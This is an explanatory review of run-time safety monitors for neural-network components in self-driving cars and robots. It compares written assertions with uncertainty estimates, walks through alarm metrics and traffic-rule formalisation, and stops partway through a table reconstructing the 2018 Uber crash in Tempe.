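# Run-time monitoring of learned components: assertions and uncertainty estimates as ways to detect failure

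## Learned components, their failures and run-time monitors

Run-time monitoring means watching a system while it operates and raising an alarm when it is failing or close to failing. The idea is older than machine learning. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) lists other names for it, including "safety kernel", "guardian agent" and, in railway signalling, "safety bag". Neural networks now steer cars and move robot arms, and a monitor for such a system can use assertions or uncertainty estimates to detect failure. An assertion is a written condition, such as "the car is inside its lane", that a program checks as true or false during operation. An uncertainty estimate is a graded score of how unsure the network is about its output. A related score, the novelty score, measures how unlike the training data an input is.

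A learned component, usually a neural network, is a part of a system whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it as rules. Testing before release cannot settle whether the component is safe. Ferreira and colleagues give four reasons: nobody specified what the network should do with each image, nobody can easily trace how it reaches an output, there are far too many possible images to test, and the network can be wrong with high confidence.

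In a car, the learned component may do all the driving. Such an end-to-end controller is a single network that takes in a camera image and outputs a steering angle. Many of the monitoring experiments use NVIDIA's DAVE-2, a network that imitates recorded human driving. The alternative is a chain of modules, which *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes. Perception finds the vehicles and pedestrians nearby and puts a box around each. Prediction extends their paths a short way into the future. Planning picks a path for the car that avoids them, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Any of these modules can be learned. Other designs combine a learned component with a conventional controller. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) studies an unmanned aircraft in which a network of about 100 layers uses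 a wing camera to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway centreline, and a conventional feedback controller does the steering.

What a monitor can check depends on how the system is laid out. A chain of modules produces intermediate outputs, such as bounding boxes and planned paths, that an engineer can write rules about, while an end-to-end network exposes only its input image and the steering angle it outputs.

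A lane-keeping car with an end-to-end controller is the simplest test bed and a good running example. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) drive one around a simulated track at a constant 30 mph. At that speed it covers about 40 metres in three seconds, and earlier work in the same simulator suggested that three seconds' warning is enough to avoid a failure. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) define failure as the car leaving the road, which happens once it strays from the middle by more than half the width of the track.

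### Errors and failures

An error is a wrong output of the learned component at one moment. A failure is an unacceptable outcome for the whole system, such as a car off the road or an object on the floor. Each can occur without the other.

Errors often don't cause failures. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) gives the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance from it. In a traffic simulation in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024), a network wrongly predicts that some parked cars will turn, which causes no harm. In another scene, the network wrongly predicts that a stopped truck will drive off, and the robot car starts a lane change and collides. The network makes the same kind of mistake in both scenes, and the surroundings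 determine whether it is dangerous.

Wang and colleagues measured how often errors in one module make the whole system fail. They took 100 successful simulated drives, added random noise to the output of one module at a time, and repeated each experiment three times. Small noise, such as shifting predicted or planned positions by up to 10 centimetres, made the system fail in 1 to 3% of drives, depending on the module. Moderate noise did so in 6 to 17%, and extreme noise (up to a metre on predicted positions, half a metre on planned ones) in 19 to 45%. Real errors may cause failure more often than these figures suggest, because random noise partly cancels from one moment to the next, whereas a network that misreads a snow-covered lane marking will probably misread it again in the next image.

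That kind of persistence also causes failures when each individual error is small. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) describes a simulated drive in which the study's steering network was less than one degree off on every image, but the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre. This happens through feedback, because each steering angle changes the next camera image and a bias too small to matter in one image keeps pushing the car the same way. By simple geometry, an ordinary car that held its front wheels one degree off for three seconds at 30 mph would finish about five metres to the side. One of the study's three networks had acceptable prediction error but drove unacceptably in 57 of 90 scenarios, and the reverse happened in none.

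A robot can fail even when its learned component works correctly. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, lists sensor drift, communication delay and worn actuators among the faults that can turn a sound command into an unsafe movement.

A low average prediction error does not show that a model drives well. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two models with identical prediction error can differ dramatically in how well they drive, and *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still described the link between recorded-data scores and on-road performance as unclear. Even a monitor that detected errors perfectly would therefore raise alarms over harmless ones and give no warning while small ones added up. Sharifi and colleagues criticize most existing monitors for looking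 for mispredictions when the aim is to avoid violating safety requirements.

### From signal to fallback

*Run-Time Performance Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) defines run-time monitoring as checking a robot's performance in deployment, where ground-truth labels are not available. The missing labels make monitoring hard. A tester can compare each steering angle with the correct one, but a monitor on the road doesn't have the correct angle and has to use a substitute.

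That stand-in is the signal, the first step in a loop that repeats for every image or short stretch of driving. For the lane-keeping car, it might be the distance from the lane centre or the disagreement between several networks trained for the same task. The monitor uses the signal to compute either a verdict (condition met or broken) or a score. It raises an alarm as soon as the condition is broken or the score passes a preset threshold, and the alarm starts a fallback. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (2021) describes two options, asking a human operator to take control or triggering a safety manoeuvre that engineers planned in advance.

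Ferreira and colleagues observe that most research on monitoring does not address what happens after the alarm. Fallbacks are harder to design than they look. Switching to a simpler controller that does not use the suspect network is difficult for a car that depends on cameras, because it can hardly find its lane without a network. The default is then to hand over to a human driver or apply the emergency brake. A handover is hazardous when there are only seconds to react, and so is braking hard on a motorway. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that the robots it surveys can also do harm by stopping suddenly while they balance or carry a load. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, distinguishes detection from recovery and points out that even a safe stop leaves the task unfinished.

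*RoboMonitor* (2026) reports a test of the whole loop, from detection to recovery, on a real robot that packs reels. The experimenters counted 18 failures in 40 trials. The monitor detected 15 of them, with no false triggers, and the robot recovered from 13 of those 15, so it finished the job in 35 trials. Eighteen failures are too few to estimate the detection or recovery rate precisely. Each reading took about a fifth of a second, in which time our car would travel about 2.5 metres of its 40-metre budget.

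### Counting alarms

An alarm is true if it comes before or during a failure, and false otherwise. Suppose the car drives for 50 minutes, and an analyst cuts the recording into 1,000 stretches of three seconds, 20 of which came right before a failure. The counts below are invented.

| | Failure followed | No failure followed |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 12 |
| No alarm | 2 | 968 |

Precision is the share of alarms that were true, here 18 of 30, or 60%. Recall is the share of failures that the monitor caught, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Plain accuracy is a poor measure here, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right on 980 of 1,000 stretches.

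Grewal and colleagues combine precision P and recall R in the F3 score, which weights recall well above precision on the ground that a missed failure costs more than a false alarm:

F3 = 10 × P × R / (9 × P + R)

For the monitor in the table, this gives 5.4 / 6.3, or 0.86. Swapping the two figures, so that precision is 90% and recall 60%, lowers the score to 0.62. A monitor can therefore have a high F3 and still raise many false alarms. The one in the table raises a false alarm about every four minutes, which few drivers would tolerate for long.

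Precision also depends on how often the system fails. If failures were ten times rarer and the monitor were just as good, the monitor would catch an average of 1.8 failures per 1,000 stretches and still raise about 12 false alarms, so precision would drop from 60% to 13%. A test set in which failures are much more common than in operation therefore overstates the precision the monitor would have in use.

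Loosening a monitor's threshold raises recall but lowers precision. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) gives an example from outside robotics, a monitor that looks for repetitive behaviour in replays of software agents' recorded runs. At a strict threshold, every alarm was correct, but the monitor caught only 11.3% of failures. At a looser one, it caught 85.2%, with a precision of 86.4%. The F3 scores were 0.12 and 0.85 respectively.

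AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, allows a comparison without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen stretch before a failure scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose three stretches before failures score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the 12 possible pairs, 11 are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.92. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The measure suits graded scores, since a check that only passes or fails has no threshold to vary. It doesn't show where to put the threshold, which an engineer still has to decide.

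### Where the signal comes from, and what form it takes

The contrast between assertions and uncertainty estimates conflates two distinctions. The first is the source of the signal, which can be a requirement that somebody wrote down or a measure of uncertainty computed from the network or its input, including measures of how unfamiliar the input is. The second is the form of the signal, which can be pass/fail or a matter of degree. Either source can take either form, as the lane-keeping car shows.

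| Source | Pass or fail | A degree |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirement | The car is within 1.5 m of the lane centre, or it is not. | The car is still 0.4 m inside the 1.5 m limit. |
| The component's own doubt | The network gives no steering angle for this image, because it falls outside what the network can handle. | Five networks trained for the same task differ by three degrees on the steering angle. |

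All four have counterparts in the literature. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* turns driving rules into conditions that a vehicle keeps or breaks. Sharifi and colleagues take the rule "stay within 5 metres of the centreline" and subtract the 5 metres from the actual distance. The resulting margin is negative while the vehicle keeps the rule and zero or above once it breaks it. Asaadi and colleagues include a yes-or-no flag for camera images unlike the training data. Grewal and colleagues use the spread of several predictions for the same image.

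The usual comparison is between the top left and bottom right cells, which differ in both source and form. If the uncertainty estimate gives the earlier warning, it may be because the estimate contains information that no written condition does. But any graded signal might have done as well, because it can be seen rising before it crosses a limit, and in that case a margin would work too. Only a comparison that holds either source or form fixed can distinguish these explanations.

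Checking a written requirement takes a trustworthy, independent reference, which is often hard to get during operation. Sharifi and colleagues can compute their margin because satellite positioning gives the vehicle's location independently of the camera network. Estimating a network's uncertainty requires no outside reference, but the common methods require access to the network's internals or its training data, and companies that buy a learned component from a supplier frequently have neither.

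## Assertions on the outputs of a learned component

Assertions began as a way to check programs by hand. João Ferreira's lecture slides *Software Specification* quote a 1947 report by Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann, who planned their programs as flow diagrams. At some points in a diagram they drew an "assertion box", which stated what had to be true of the variables whenever the program reached that point.

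Alan Turing explained in a 1949 talk how such statements help someone check a long program. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, reproduces much of the text. Turing compared checking a program to checking a sum of five four-digit numbers. A checker who has only the numbers and the grand total must redo the whole addition at one sitting, because of the carries. If the person who did the sum also noted the total of each column, the checker can take the columns one at a time. Turing wanted programmers to provide definite statements about the state of the machine at chosen points. A checker could verify each statement separately, and together they would imply that the program was right.

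Programs now evaluate assertions as they run. *Assertions* (Hoare, 2003) defines these as true-or-false formulas placed at points in the program text where they should always be true. The function below, adapted from one of Hoare's examples, divides whole numbers by repeated subtraction.

```
def divide(dividend, divisor):
    assert dividend >= 0 and divisor > 0
    remainder, quotient = dividend, 0
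    while remainder >= divisor:
        remainder = remainder - divisor
        quotient = quotient + 1
    assert 0 <= remainder < divisor
    assert dividend == quotient * divisor + remainder
    return quotient, remainder
```

The opening assertion states what the caller has to guarantee. If the divisor were zero, the remainder would never shrink, and the program would loop forever without reaching the closing assertions. According to *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019), Turing's 1949 talk also dealt with showing that a routine ends. The closing assertions specify division completely, because only one pair of quotient and remainder satisfies both.

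Suppose a programmer types `>` instead of `>=` in the fourth line. Dividing 7 by 3 still gives 2, remainder 1. Dividing 6 by 3 stops one step too early, with a quotient of 1 and a remainder of 3. The final equation still holds, but the remainder is not smaller than the divisor, so the assertion above it fails. If the assertions are right, this proves that the program has a bug. The bug must be in these few lines, because the caller met the preconditions.

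Hoare reports a count of more than a quarter of a million assertions in the code of Microsoft Office. Developers used them mainly for testing. A failed assertion during an overnight test saved the program's state for a programmer to examine the next morning. Developers often removed assertions from the version they shipped, but many teams left them in as run-time monitors, so that a failure would start a recovery routine before the program could crash.

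### From programs to models

Nobody can write closing assertions like these for a network that finds cars in camera images, because they would have to define in code what a car looks like. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, did not attempt a complete specification. They had noticed that models make certain errors repeatedly, and that a developer can often write code to recognise such an error without knowing the right answer. They define a model assertion as any function that takes the recent inputs and outputs of one or more models and signals when an error is likely. It can return yes or no, or a number for how severe the error seems. If it does not signal an error, it has only failed to find the type it checks for, and it may have missed an error of that type.

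One of their assertions came from contacts at a self-driving company, who had noticed that camera and lidar models sometimes disagreed. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional point cloud. One network draws three-dimensional boxes around the vehicles in the point cloud, and another draws flat boxes around the vehicles in the camera image. The assertion projects each lidar box onto the image and counts the lidar boxes that no camera box overlaps. If the lidar network finds three vehicles and the camera network finds only two of them, the count is 1.

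At least one of the networks must then be wrong, though the count doesn't show which. In one example from the driving data, both were wrong. The camera network had missed a car on the right, and the lidar network had drawn the truck on the left too large. The short sample function that Kang and colleagues print only checks whether each lidar box has a matching camera box. Catching a camera box with no matching lidar box would take a second loop.

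The flicker check needs only one sensor. Kang and colleagues ran a vehicle detector on night video from a street camera. The detector had been trained on still photographs and handled each frame separately, so it would find a car in one frame, lose it in the next and find it again in the third. The check first links the boxes across frames, giving each new box a number that it keeps for as long as it persists. It then raises a flag if a numbered vehicle vanishes and comes back within a set time. Real cars don't disappear and return like this, although a passing van could hide one for a moment.

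Many checks have this structure, so Kang and colleagues built a general version into their software library. The developer provides a function that gives each output an identifier, a function that lists the attributes that should stay the same for that identifier, and a time limit T. The library generates the assertions from these. For the street camera, the identifier is the number of the tracked box and the attribute is the type of vehicle. If vehicle 7 is a car in nine frames and a truck in the tenth, the assertion fails, and the library proposes "car" as the correction because it is the most common value. The time limit is used to detect flicker. By default, an object may appear or disappear only once within any T seconds.

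The same interface works for different tasks. For television news, the identifier can be the name a face-recognition model gives a person, and the attributes are gender and hair colour. For heart recordings, the identifier is the type of rhythm the network reports. T is 30 seconds because European cardiology guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal to diagnose atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. A network that switches from one rhythm to another and back within 30 seconds has therefore made at least one error.

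### How often the flags were right

To test each assertion, Kang and colleagues randomly chose 50 of the cases it had flagged and checked by hand whether the model's output was wrong. The line counts in the table include shared helper code, such as the function that computes how much two boxes overlap.

| Assertion | What it flags | Lines of code | Model wrong, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| news | A person's attributes change within a scene | 39 | 50 |
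| ECG | Heart rhythm switches and switches back within 30 s | 50 | 50 |
| flicker | A vehicle vanishes too briefly | 60 | 48 |
| appear | A vehicle is present too briefly | 35 | 44 |
| multibox | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 28 | 50 |
| agree | Lidar and camera boxes do not match | 28 | 49 |

Precision was thus between 88 and 100%. Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code, or fewer than 25 excluding the helpers. For the six wrong flags from "appear" and the two from "flicker", the detector's output was correct, but the code that linked boxes from frame to frame had made a mistake. An assertion that depends on tracking can therefore be wrong because of a tracking error.

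These are good results for such simple code, but several features of the test favoured the assertions. The researchers who supplied the 50 hours of news footage already knew it was problematic. The vehicle detectors were also weak. On a standard accuracy score where 100 is perfect, the camera detector got 34.4 on the street video and 10.6 on the driving data. Precision falls as errors become rarer, so with a better detector, a larger share of the same assertions' flags would probably be false. The samples were also small, and 50 correct flags out of 50 are compatible with a true precision of about 93%.

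Precision also has a narrower meaning here than it did for the lane-keeping car, because Kang and colleagues counted a flag as correct if the model's output was wrong, even if the error could not have led to a failure.

Precision on flagged cases does not measure how many errors go unflagged. Measuring that requires checking outputs that passed, which Kang and colleagues did only once, for human labels. A labelling company drew 469 boxes on 1,000 frames of the street video. A manual check found that 32 boxes had the wrong vehicle type, and an assertion that each tracked object should keep the same label caught 4 of them (12.5%). The assertion cannot detect the error when an annotator labels a van as a truck in every frame, because the label never changes. People's labelling errors may differ from a network's, so the 12.5% is not an estimate of recall for the other assertions.

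Kang and colleagues also found that the assertions caught some errors the detector had made with high confidence. When they retrained the detector on flagged frames, using the library's automatic corrections as labels, its score on the street video rose from 34.4 to 49.9. They did not thoroughly test the assertions in real time, and they warn that the extra computation could matter in a vehicle that has to react quickly.

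### Four kinds of assertion

The simplest assertions are range limits, such as a rule that the lane-keeping car's steering angle must not exceed what the wheels can physically do. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a study of practitioners, found teams that write such limits for both the inputs and the predictions of their models. Some teams also compare how often each prediction occurs with the frequency they expect from their knowledge of the subject. Others wanted conditional rules about how a model should behave in a particular scenario, but much of the knowledge needed for them had not been written down. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool", one practitioner said. The multibox check is close to a range limit, since it caps how much three vehicles may overlap in one image. Greater overlap is unlikely but possible, so the check can fire on a correct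 output.

Temporal consistency checks compare outputs with earlier ones. The flicker and heart-rhythm checks are examples, and a similar check for the lane-keeping car could forbid the steering angle from jumping from hard left to hard right between two images. Such checks need frequent samples. The public driving dataset that Kang and colleagues used has only two frames per second, and a vehicle can easily enter or leave the picture in half a second. They therefore tested the flicker check only on video from a fixed street camera.

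Checking whether sensors agree requires at least two sources that report on the same thing. These could be a lidar and a camera, two cameras with overlapping views, or several models that process the same image. A car with a single camera and a single network has nothing to compare unless engineers add another source, such as satellite positioning and a map. The check also can't detect an error that both sources make, such as missing the same pedestrian.

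Rules about behaviour apply to what the whole system does. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring methods, distinguishes such rules, for example staying in lane and yielding to pedestrians, from checks on a model's outputs. Engineers typically write these rules and test them in simulation, then reuse them as monitors on the road. The distinction matches the one between errors in a model's output and failures of the system. A steering error of under one degree, like those that added up in the simulated drive described earlier, would pass any reasonable range limit, and would also pass a consistency check if it hardly changed from image to image. A rule that the car must stay within 1.5 metres of the lane centre would catch the drift, but only once the car had gone that far.

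Kang and colleagues list one more type of assertion, which changes the input slightly and checks that the output stays the same. For example, adding a little noise to an image should not change the network's label from car to truck. These checks take more computation because the network has to process each image at least twice.

### Road rules as assertions

Traffic law is an obvious source of behaviour rules for a car, but it was written for people. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, call the rules "fuzzy and not well defined". For example, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep a safe distance without making clear how large it is. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, had to define this distance before they could build a program to check it.

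*Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* describes a procedure for translating the UK Highway Code into assertions. An engineer takes one clause, rephrases it as a question that an outside observer could answer, and writes the answer as a logical condition. Another person then reviews the condition, because there is no automatic way to confirm that it matches the clause's meaning. A single rule can easily need five to ten assertions.

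One clause of Rule 163 tells drivers not to get too close to the vehicle they intend to overtake. As a question, this becomes whether the gap is large enough at the moment the car begins to cross the centre line. The rule gives no distance, so the engineers chose the car's stopping distance, which is the distance covered while a driver reacts plus the distance needed to brake. They fitted a formula to the Highway Code's own table, with v in miles per hour and the result in metres:

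stopping distance = 0.300v + (0.058 − 0.011v + 0.015v²)

At 30 mph this comes to about 22 metres. The assertion fails if the gap is smaller than that while the car is crossing the line.

Some rules apply at every moment, like staying on the road, and others only at a particular one, like the gap at the start of overtaking. Still others concern what happened earlier or what has to happen next. Engineers often write them in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes it as a way to turn safety rules in everyday language into formulas. Take the rule that a driver leaving a motorway must have been indicating for the previous five seconds:

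**G** (crossing → **H**≤5s indicating)

**G** means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and **H**≤5s means "at every moment from five seconds ago until now". The formula means that whenever the car is crossing into the exit lane, its indicator has been on continuously for the past five seconds. A monitor can check this with a single timer that starts when the indicator comes on and resets when it goes off. If the indicator came on at second 8 and the car crosses at second 12, the timer is at four seconds and the assertion fails at once.

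A rule about the future takes longer to check. If a car that starts indicating must enter the exit lane within ten seconds, the monitor may have to wait the full ten seconds before it can report a violation.

A monitor must also check only the rules that apply to the current situation. A check that the car is braking smoothly will always fail when the car ought to be accelerating, causing repeated nuisance alarms. Some clauses are impossible to check from outside. For example, Rule 163 also includes an instruction not to assume that one can simply follow an overtaking vehicle ahead, which can't be checked because no sensor measures what a driver or a network assumes.

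Even for a measurable rule, whether a car passes can depend on hidden intentions. Rule 162 requires the road to be sufficiently clear before a driver overtakes, and the clear distance needed depends on how briskly the car will pull out and cut back in. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* reports three simulated overtakes at 25 mph with an oncoming car. The overtaking car drove in the same moderate style each time, and only the distance to the oncoming car varied. Each run was then checked against the distances needed for a relaxed, a moderate and an aggressive overtake.

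| Distance to oncoming car | What happened | Relaxed | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 m | Safe overtake | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 58 m | Missed by less than 1 m | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 36 m | Head-on collision | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Only the moderate assumption, which matched how the car drove, distinguished the safe run from the other two. The relaxed assumption would have raised a false alarm in the safe run, and the aggressive one would have failed to flag the near miss. A monitor without access to the car's plan must rely on an assumed driving style. Assuming the most cautious style avoids missed dangers but produces more false alarms.

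Most of this work covers a few rules at a time. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff turned to intersections because safe distance and speed, though comparatively easy to formalise, account for only 16.1% and 10.8% of accidents in the figures they cite. In two simulated scenarios in *μDrive* (2024), the open-source driving system Apollo crashed at an intersection because it broke the rule that turning vehicles give way to those going straight.

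Language models can now do part of the translation. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes a system called TR2MTL that turns traffic rules in ordinary English into temporal logic. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a pipeline that derives the legal requirements that apply in a given traffic scenario. This saves labour, but where the law gives no number, someone still has to choose one or approve the model's choice.

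A monitor still needs the positions of other vehicles to check a rule written in logic. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* also tested checks on real video of a person overtaking in light rain. A neural network located the vehicles in each frame, and the checks compared their positions with the stopping distances of both cars. A dip and a bend hid an oncoming car until about six seconds into the manoeuvre. When it came into view, all three checks that involved it failed together. They soon returned to "pass" for a few frames, because the car was still small in the picture and the video was poor, and then failed for good. The danger was still present in those frames, but the assertions, though correct, relied on the network to locate the car.

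## Why pass-or-fail checks fit conventional software better than learned control

Assertions suit the division function shown earlier almost perfectly. Its two closing lines define the right answer completely, and if one of them fails, the program can stop before anything uses the wrong result. A network that steers a car offers neither advantage. The argument that assertions fit such a network less well rests on four claims:

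1. A program step has a correct result that somebody can state, but nobody can write down the correct steering angle for every camera image.
2. One wrong steering angle is usually harmless, and failures build up over many of them.
3. The conditions that are easy to write, such as "the car is in its lane", become false only when it is too late to act.
4. The properties of an output that a program can easily check, such as its size, are often not the ones that go wrong.

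### Nobody can write down the correct steering angle

A test oracle is a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect software behaviour, and the difficulty of finding one is called the oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to William Howden in 1978. They judge an oracle against an imaginary one that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. The closing assertions of the division function are both sound and complete. The check on whether lidar and camera agree is nearly complete, since nearly everything it flagged was wrong, but it isn't sound, because it accepts any error that both networks make.

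*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) points out two obstacles to checking steering angles. The best angle for a new scene is generally unknown, and even if it were known, it would be hard to say in advance how large a deviation counts as an error. Classification is easier to check, because if a person sees a handwritten 7 and the network outputs 1, the network is wrong. A steering angle two degrees away from a human driver's may be a mistake or another acceptable way to take the bend.

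Sometimes a correct output exists but becomes known too late to use. Wang and colleagues built a separate check for each module of a driving system from the simulator's record of what happened. For the prediction module, the correct output was the path the other vehicle later took. They then reran failed drives with the suspect module's outputs replaced by correct ones. This prevented about 89% of the failures that the checks had traced to perception or prediction, and all of those traced to planning or control, so the checks had usually identified the right module. A car on the road could not run these checks, because it would need to know what the other driver was about to do.

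The problem also affects testing before release. According to *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025), expected outcomes for autonomous systems are often missing or hard to establish. Without them, an automated test can't show whether an update has made the system worse.

But conventional software has an oracle problem too. Barr and colleagues write that in most industrial testing, testers have no formal specification or assertions and have to check the results by hand. Using language models to write the checks has not solved this. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviews 83 studies of such checks. In 38 of them, researchers reported weak or missing assertions, which let faults through. In 11, they reported assertions so strict that they rejected correct behaviour.

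The division function is thus an unusually easy case, and it makes the difference between software and learned control look larger than it is. Still, a person with enough time can usually determine whether a program's result is right, for example by recalculating a payroll total. More time would not help them decide whether two degrees or three was the right steering angle for one image if either would have kept the car in its lane.

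### Using the model's own reasoning as the specification

Some recent driving models produce something like a specification themselves. These vision-language-action models (VLAs) turn camera images and a verbal instruction into motion. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 outputs a planned path for the next 6.4 seconds and a short statement of what it will do and why, for instance that it will slow down because the light ahead is red. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested whether a monitor could check the path against the statement.

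This only makes sense if the statement is reliable. Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of statements and paths in a simulator that reconstructs real drives. They judged by hand whether each statement was true to the scene, safe to follow and coherent. Fifty statements failed, 43 of them because the camera images did not support them. One, for example, cited a vehicle directly ahead that was in the next lane. Of the 75 statements about keeping to the lane, 61 were reliable, compared with only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes. The researchers picked scenes for variety, so the failure rate of one third is not an estimate for everyday driving.

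For 26 of the 100 reliable statements, the path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. To find these cases automatically, the monitor uses a second model, usually a language model, to rate how well the statement and the path agree on a scale from 1 to 5. A first version described the path only relative to the car's initial heading, so it confused bends in the road with manoeuvres. In one case, the stated plan was to nudge left around a trash bin. The road curved right, so the car ended up 6.58 metres to the right of its initial heading, and the monitor raised a false alarm. Relative to the lane centre, the car had moved left as stated, from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left.

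Adding positions relative to the lane improved results with all four rating models that Yu and colleagues tried. F1 scores, which weight precision and recall equally, rose from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82. A monitor that matched phrases to movements by fixed rules scored 0.38.

Inconsistent paths were also more often unsafe. The researchers labelled 7 of the 26 inconsistent paths unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 consistent ones (3%). A split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 times. With so few cases, the true rate for inconsistent paths could plausibly be anywhere between 14% and 46%.

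The lane-aware monitor flagged all seven of the unsafe inconsistent paths, whichever model did the rating. It also flagged between 18 and 38 of the 91 safe paths, so at best about one in four of its alarms was for an unsafe path. An ordinary assertion that no other road user should be within the area the car could reach in two seconds did worse, flagging four of the nine unsafe paths and 33 safe ones. On a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, the lane-aware monitor flagged between 7 and 10.

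A monitor on the road would perform worse than this because nobody would have removed the unreliable statements first. Yu and colleagues left 50 pairs out of the test, and those pairs contained 8 of the collection's 17 unsafe paths. Speed is also an obstacle. The car replans ten times a second, but one of the language models took 3.75 seconds per verdict, enough time for about 38 new plans. The only rating model that was nearly fast enough had the lowest F1 score, 0.65.

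The method avoids the oracle problem by checking whether the path matches the stated plan, which a program can do, rather than whether the path is the right one, which nobody can determine. Like a check for agreement between lidar and camera, it can miss errors, since a path that accurately follows a bad plan passes.

### Most wrong outputs do no harm

When an assertion in a division function fails, the result is wrong and will stay wrong. A wrong steering angle, by contrast, lasts only until the next image, when the network can correct the car's course. Stocco and colleagues therefore argue for defining misbehaviour by whether the whole vehicle meets its requirements, separately from whether individual outputs are wrong.

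A monitor that flagged every wrong angle would raise many needless alarms, more because of feedback than because of learning. Hand-written cruise control also issues slightly wrong throttle commands and corrects them a moment later, so an assertion that each command must be exactly right would be just as useless there. The contrast between conventional software and learned control combines two differences: whether engineers wrote the component or fitted it to data, and whether its outputs change its own later inputs. Dividing two numbers is so easy to check partly because it involves no feedback.

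Assertions can account for errors that build up gradually by covering a longer stretch of time. For the lane-keeping car, an assertion could require that the steering average no more than half a degree to either side of what the mapped road calls for over any three seconds. This could catch a small, persistent bias that looks harmless in each image.

Yu and colleagues tried a simple version of this idea, raising an alarm only when two plans in a row disagreed with their statements. On the 92 pairs with enough history, this removed most of the false alarms but also about a third of the correct ones. Precision rose from 0.58 to 0.88, recall fell from 0.88 to 0.60, and the F1 score barely changed.

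### The easy conditions fail too late

Suppose the lane-keeping car has an assertion that it must stay within 1.5 metres of the lane centre, and its front wheels are stuck one degree off at 30 mph. After t seconds, the car is about 0.58t² metres from the centre. The assertion fails after 1.6 seconds, when the car is already on its way out of the lane. Tightening the limit to 1 metre raises the alarm only 0.3 seconds sooner and adds false alarms whenever the car wanders harmlessly. A monitor could instead forecast how much of the margin will remain and raise the alarm before it runs out.

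Detecting an error late matters less in a conventional program, which can halt between steps before it uses the wrong result. A moving car can't stop in the time between two camera images. The same is true of any moving machine, whether its controller was programmed or learned.

Late alarms can't protect the people in the car at the time, but they still have some uses. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* suggests marking rule violations in a car's data log, so that investigators can look for the causes of an accident, as they do with an aircraft's flight recorder. Insurers could also use the violation counts to adjust premiums.

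Some conditions that are easy to write do fail early, however. "The car is in its lane" fails late because it describes the harm itself, or something very close to it. But many traffic rules describe precautions, which a car can break well before anything bad happens. For instance, the check on the gap before overtaking applies when the car begins to pull out, some time before any head-on collision. Checks on perception outputs may fail even earlier.

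### When a check would have fired in Tempe

Kang and colleagues mention a fatal crash that involved errors like those their assertions are designed to detect. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at about 45 mph in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct what its software had computed.

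| Seconds before impact | Class the software gave her | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
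| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

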